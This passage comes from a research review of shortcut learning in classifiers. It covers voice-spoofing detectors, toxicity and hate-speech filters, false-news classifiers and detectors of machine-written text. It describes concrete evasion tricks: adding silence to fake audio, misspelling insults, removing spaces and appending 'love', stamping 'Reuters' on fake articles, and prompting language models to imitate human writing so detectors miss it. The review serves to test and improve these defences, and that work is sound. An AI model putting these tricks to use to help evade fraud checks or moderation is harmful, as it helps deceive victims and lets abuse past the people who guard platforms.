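The length of the silence may not explain all of this. A silent stretch of a real recording contains faint noise from the room and the microphone, which a synthesiser may not reproduce perfectly. A detector could reasonably use that noise, and trimming the silence removes it too.

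### Adding silence to a fake

Fraudsters would add silence to a fake rather than trim it from a real recording, and this takes almost no effort. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* by adding four seconds of silence to the start of fake recordings. They measured the effect with detection cost, which combines missed fakes and false alarms into one number. The figures below cover three of their detectors, and the costs under attack are calculated from the reported increases.

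| Detector's training | Cost before | Cost with added silence |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, silence kept | 0.004 | About 0.26 |
| ASVspoof 2019, silence sometimes trimmed | 0.203 | About 0.30 |
| ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, silence kept | 0.006 | About 0.10 |

The first detector's cost rose more than 60-fold, partly because it started near zero. The detectors analyse only about four seconds of audio, so if the researchers added the silence before cutting recordings to that length, it would have pushed out almost all the speech, which may also have raised the cost. But adding the silence at the end, where it is less likely to displace speech, still raised the cost more than 40-fold.

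Trimming silence during training clearly reduced the second detector's reliance on it, since the attack raised its error score by only about half. But this detector made far more mistakes to begin with, so it was still no better under attack than the first. An engineer who looked only at the relative increase would greatly overestimate how much safer it was against this attack. The second detector did generalise better to newer datasets.

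The third detector did best under attack, although its cost rose about 16-fold. Rubio and colleagues emphasise that the extra data didn't remove the shortcut. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silence in the evaluation recordings but left the imbalance in the training recordings. Detectors can therefore still learn the shortcut in training, even though it no longer improves their evaluation scores.

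Researchers have also built attacks that exploit this weakness. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one, SiFDetectCracker, which alters the parts of a recording that contain no speech, such as silence and background noise. The attacker only needs to submit recordings to the detector and see the results.

### Finding other cues from the scores

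Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, propose a more general way to look for such cues without examining the detector's internals. In one version, they plant a cue by altering all the recordings of one class in the training data, then alter either the same class or the opposite class in the test data.

The table shows equal error rates for AASIST, a neural network detector, after training on data in which the genuine recordings were altered. The last column is closest to an attack because its fakes have the cue that the detector learned to associate with real voices.

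| Planted change | Genuine test recordings altered | Fake test recordings altered |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| MP3 compression | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Loudness adjustment | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Silence blanked out | 1.3% | 1.9% |

An error rate near 100% means the detector ranked almost every fake above the genuine recordings. Blanking out the silence had little effect here, but it raised the error rate to 27.1% when the researchers altered the fakes in training and the genuine recordings in the test. An engineer who tested only one of these setups could miss a shortcut.

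As with other planted shortcuts, this shows what a detector can learn. To study cues already present in a dataset, Sahidullah and colleagues use a regression that needs only the detector's scores and some measurements of the recordings:

score = μ + d·y + β·ℓ + speaker effect + attack effect + error.

Here y is 1 for a genuine recording and 0 for a fake, and μ and d are constants. The value ℓ measures how strongly the suspected cue, such as the proportion of silence, points to a genuine recording. The researchers calculate ℓ by comparing how common the cue's value is among genuine and fake training recordings. They estimate β separately for each class. If β is far from zero, the score varies with the cue even among recordings of the same class.

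For genuine recordings, AASIST's score was much more strongly related to the proportion of silence (β = 3.89) than to the noise level (β = −0.18). But for fakes, the β for silence was −1.49. Fakes whose silence looked more genuine scored slightly worse, so an attacker relying on the regression would not add silence, even though Rubio and colleagues found that adding it helped.

The two studies used different detectors and measured silence differently. The regression also can't separate the effect of silence from the effects of other features that occur with it. An engineer could use the regression to choose which cues to test, then add those cues to fake recordings and see whether the detector accepts more of the recordings.

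Both versions still require someone to suspect a cue first. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) suggests an easily overlooked one, the characteristic voice that speech synthesisers often have. A detector may learn to recognise that voice instead of signs of synthesis. A fraudster who clones a customer's voice might get past such a detector without hiding any flaws in the synthetic speech.

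## Content moderation: toxicity, false news and machine-written text

A fraudster can compare the cost of a change with the money it brings in. People who post abuse on social networks are mostly not after money, but if they disguise a post, they risk readers missing the point or never seeing it. False alarms matter too, because a filter that flags an innocent post as abuse silences its author.

### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

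Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a neural network that detects toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make people leave a discussion. Google's Jigsaw unit had trained it on 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

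The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were therefore toxic, compared with about a tenth of all comments. The same calculation gives 11% for "black", so that word alone gave the network almost no information about whether a comment was toxic.

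To weaken the correlation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They then tested the network on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything". Their measure of bias was

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the network flags, and FPRₜ is the same share for sentences containing identity word t. The sum fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%. On ordinary comments the AUC hardly moved, from 0.960 to 0.959, so an engineer who checked only that figure would have noticed neither the bias nor the improvement.

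Testing each group's comments separately can miss the bias too. In a made-up example from Dixon and colleagues, a model separates toxic from harmless comments containing the word "short" with an AUC of 0.93. But it scores all of these comments too high, so harmless comments with "short" outrank toxic comments without it. Mixing these comments with an equal number of general ones lowers the AUC to 0.79.

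Abusers can gain little from this bias. Adding "gay" only raises a comment's toxicity score, and leaving it out of an insult aimed at gay people may leave readers unsure who the target is. The bias hurts innocent speakers more, because the word is a conserved feature for them. A man can't say that he is gay without using the word or a synonym, and he usually doesn't know that it raises his comment's score.

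Abusers benefit if they can make their target clear without naming it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with over five million queries and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They missed too much hate speech that used coded messages instead of naming a group and flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

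### Misspelled insults

In February 2017, soon after Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tried to fool it by altering the insults in nine abusive phrases from its own website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*). They made the changes by hand. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. All nine phrases scored at least 79% before the changes and at most 20% after.

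The attack required only the scores the website showed to everyone. A misspelling that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an abuser could compile a list once and reuse it.

The researchers also added "not" to the original phrases, which made most of them harmless. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" still received a toxicity score of 84%, and none of the nine phrases fell below 65%. Perspective's scores apparently depended on the insulting words and depended little on whether the sentence negated them.

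Nine hand-picked phrases can't show how often such tricks work, and these misspellings soon became less effective. When Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) repeated them for *All You Need is "Love"*, the scores ranged from 38% to 94%. They concluded that Google had updated the service.

### Friendly words in hateful posts

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research. Two processed posts as short runs of characters, and five as whole words. The researchers altered hateful posts by adding typing errors, replacing letters with digits, inserting spaces inside words, removing all spaces, appending 10 to 50 common English words, or appending 10 to 50 words common in the non-hateful training posts. Appending words is the moderation equivalent of the good-word attacks on spam filters.

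The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. CNN+GRU is a type of neural network.

| Classifier | Unchanged | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Words, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
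| Words, CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Words, CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Words, CNN+GRU, hateful tweets against all others | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Words, logistic regression, three classes | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Here a simple correlation did predict which words would work better. Words from the non-hateful training posts reduced every classifier's performance more than common English words did, although the difference was sometimes tiny.

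The added words barely affected the classifier in the last row, which sorted tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neither. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which most non-hateful tweets were offensive, so ordinary words were not typical of non-hateful tweets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the added words severely degraded the performance of the CNN+GRU in the row above, which was trained on the same tweets with the two non-hateful classes merged. The type of model may also matter.

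Retraining on posts with added words restored most of the other classifiers to nearly their original scores. But the words for training and testing came from the same sources, and an abuser could look for new words, as a spammer could in Lowd and Meek's study.

The attack in the title removes all the spaces from a post and appends the word "love". It reduced every word-based classifier to an F1 of 0.01 or less. It also lowered Perspective's scores for Hosseini's nine phrases from 88–99% to 15–37%.

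The title overstates what the word "love" did. Removing the spaces was enough to defeat the word-based classifiers, since they treat a post without spaces as one unknown word. Once the spaces were gone, adding "love" lowered the scores of the two character-based classifiers only from 0.54 to 0.52 and from 0.56 to 0.55. The researchers give no Perspective scores for posts with only the spaces removed, so the word's effect there is unknown.

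They do identify an important asymmetry. Adding hateful words to a harmless post makes it hateful, but adding harmless words to a hateful post may leave it just as hateful. The next set of tests suggests why a monotonic classifier, like the malware detectors whose scores can't be lowered by adding content, would work badly here, even though the asymmetry seems to call for one.

### Tests that name the failure in advance

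*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 tests for hate speech classifiers, with 3,728 short posts in total. Eighteen tests cover different kinds of hate, and eleven use harmless posts that resemble it. To choose the tests, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. One test checks for a failure that people had already noticed on real platforms. An interviewee complained that when people quote abuse to criticise it, "that will get picked up by the system".

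The table compares error rates for three models. The researchers trained BERT on labelled tweets and tested Perspective in December 2020. The figures for Llama-3, a general-purpose language model, come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

| Content of the posts | Correct label | BERT | Perspective | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement about a group | Harmless | 79.4% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
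| Friendly statement about a group | Harmless | 78.3% | 46.0% | 14.7% |
| Negated hate, such as "No … deserves to die" | Harmless | 87.2% | 96.2% | 37.0% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 73.4% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Harmless | 60.5% | 71.6% | 70.7% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 56.1% | 26.0% | 7.8% |
| Hate with digits for letters | Hateful | 52.0% | 31.8% | 5.9% |

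A monotonic classifier would do badly on the third and fourth rows because added words can change what a sentence means. "No … deserves to die" contains every word of a death wish, and a condemnation that quotes an insult contains the whole insult. If added words could never lower the score, the classifier would have to flag both or miss the original death wish and insult. Malware detection doesn't have this problem, since added code can't make malware harmless.

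The results for harmless posts can be misleading without those for hateful ones. SiftNinja, a commercial service that Röttger and colleagues also tested, made no mistakes on neutral or friendly statements about groups, but only because it labelled almost everything harmless, and it caught just 9% of the hateful posts.

Llama-3 was much better than the older models at handling neutral mentions of groups and disguised spellings, but worse at recognising quoted hate as harmless. Other language models also misjudged quoted hate, with error rates of 76.6% for Mistral and 84.8% for Flan-T5. *Lost in Moderation* likewise found that commercial services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. Later tests therefore support HateCheck's warnings about innocent speech, although they used benchmark posts rather than records of what platforms removed.

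The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Llama-3 and may make fewer of these mistakes, but researchers are still writing tests for them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, *SoftHateBench* (2026) covers hostility that stays within a platform's written rules, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends HateCheck's approach to Southeast Asian languages.

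HateCheck was less useful for predicting attacks. Its spelling tests came after Hosseini and colleagues had shown that misspellings could fool classifiers. None of its 29 tests adds friendly words to a hateful post, an attack Gröndahl and colleagues had published two years earlier, so a classifier could pass them all and still be easy to fool this way.

### Telling Reuters from everyone else

Studies of false-news detectors often report accuracy above 99%, even though it is usually impossible to tell from an article's wording alone whether it is true. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, looked for the reason in a widely used collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles. The real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged.

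A classifier given only each article's subject label, such as "politicsNews", got every test case right, because real and fake articles had no labels in common. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Because of duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

Without the subject labels, a logistic regression had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the news agency's name and the duplicates lowered this only to 0.9814, and deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights left it at 0.926. The classifier had learned the agency's house style. The strongest remaining signs of real news were words such as "said" and the days of the week, while "video" and "featured image" suggested fake news.

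Verma retrained the classifier after removing the agency's name, so the small drop doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on that name. The same was true of likes in Twitter bot detection. A dishonest publisher could add "WASHINGTON (Reuters)" to the top of a fake article in seconds. An engineer could measure the original classifier's reliance on the name by making the same edit to fake articles and counting how many it then accepts.

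Verma instead tested whether the classifiers worked on another collection, LIAR. On 1,267 of its fact-checked political statements, three classifiers had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than answering "real" every time. These statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change in format may explain some of the failure. But the classifiers had clearly not learned a general way to recognise false claims.

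DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, relied on the house style even more than the best linear classifier did. It scored higher on ordinary test articles, 0.9993 to 0.9905. But when the test articles had different subject labels from the training articles, with the share of fakes kept the same, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.69, while the linear classifier's fell only to 0.94. Testing on later articles barely exposed this reliance, presumably because the publishers' styles hadn't changed.

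### Long articles and short ones

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a different cue, article length, in a collection of Urdu news where fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on this collection and tested it on another in which fake and real articles both averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of the new articles fake, although only half of them were. A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first was right 77% of the time.

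Length is a plausible explanation, since every article in the second collection was long compared with those in the first. But when Haroon cut all articles in the first collection to at most 50 words and retrained, F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the model evidently had other cues available. Running the original model on shortened articles from the second collection would be a better test, and would also show whether a publisher of false news could escape detection by writing shorter articles.

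The evidence from English is weaker still. Models trained on either of two English collections were right about half the time on the other. But one of the collections was the Reuters collection that Verma audited, where house style is a more likely cause of the failure than length. Haroon also reports macro F1 scores near zero for some of the failures, which can't be correct. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, so a model that labels every article fake would score about 0.33 if half the articles were fake.

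### Detecting machine-written text

Platforms may also want to know whether a person or a language model wrote a post. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on RAID, a collection that includes text from 11 language models, and tested them on two other collections.

| Detector | RAID | CHEAT, academic abstracts | M4, mixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
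| BERT | 95.3% | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| The researchers' own | 96.0% | 97.8% | 50.8% |

On the academic abstracts, BERT wrongly labelled 45.7% of human-written texts as machine-written, up from 11.8% on RAID. The researchers' own detector did well on abstracts, which they attribute to RAID also containing abstracts, but it detected only 4% of the machine-written texts in M4. The new collections differ from RAID in subject, style and the language models that wrote the text, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the new models alone.

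Sandhan and colleagues also conclude that their detector relies on brittle surface cues, because simple changes of style can fool it, but their figures support this only weakly. Adding quotation marks and attributions got 8.5% of machine-written texts past the detector, and adding typing errors got 3.3% past it. A method that searched for the most damaging changes to each text succeeded 99.3% of the time, but the altered texts were full of broken grammar and nonsense that readers would notice at once.

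*Beyond Surface Cues* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence that detectors can depend on surface cues. On an older Korean benchmark, a classifier based only on comma use did well. The researchers built a new benchmark in which human and machine-written texts had similar lengths and punctuation, partly by instructing five language models to imitate human writing habits. Someone trying to avoid detection could give a model the same instructions just as easily.

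Detectors that measure how predictable a text is performed close to chance on the new benchmark, with average AUCs of 0.50 to 0.53. The missing cues may not be the only reason, because the researchers calculated predictability with KoGPT2, a language model from 2021. Their own detector, which uses 47 features of Korean spelling, grammar and style, averaged 0.81. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, it caught only a third of the machine-written ones.

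Kim and Lee report that typing errors made detectors based on fine-tuned language models collapse, while their own detector degraded more gradually. Sandhan and colleagues found that typing errors barely affected their detector, so a trick that defeats one detector may not defeat another.

### Losing readers, and what platforms don't show

A disguise that gets past a filter can still fail with readers. Gröndahl and colleagues acknowledge that removing spaces makes a post harder to read, but they assume, without testing it, that readers can recover the message and ignore the added word. How much this matters depends on the intended audience. Someone threatening a single person needs only that person to work out the message, while someone trying to win over strangers may lose most of them with unbroken text. A publisher of false news who adopts the dry style of a news agency may lose readers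 who came for outrage or gain some who now trust the site.

People can get past keyword filters and still communicate by using a code their readers know. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes a real example, in which political activists on Weibo, a Chinese social network, replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same. But censors can also learn a code that strangers understand, so its users have to choose between reaching a large audience and keeping the code hidden for longer.

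Outsiders can rarely check how well such tricks work on large platforms. They can send posts to a commercial service and read the scores, as Hosseini and colleagues did, but a platform may use its own threshold and also consider the sender's history or complaints from other users. In 2017 the *New York Times* planned to use Perspective only to flag comments for human moderators, who could easily have read "st.upid". A service can also change without notice. Gröndahl and colleagues had to infer from the new scores that Google had updated Perspective, and couldn't see what had changed.

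Secrecy also makes attacks harder to plan, although abusers can still learn something by seeing which of their posts stay up. The best evidence would be a list of posts that a platform's classifier passed but readers understood and reported as abusive. The platform could check how many of them contained misspellings, codes or added friendly words.
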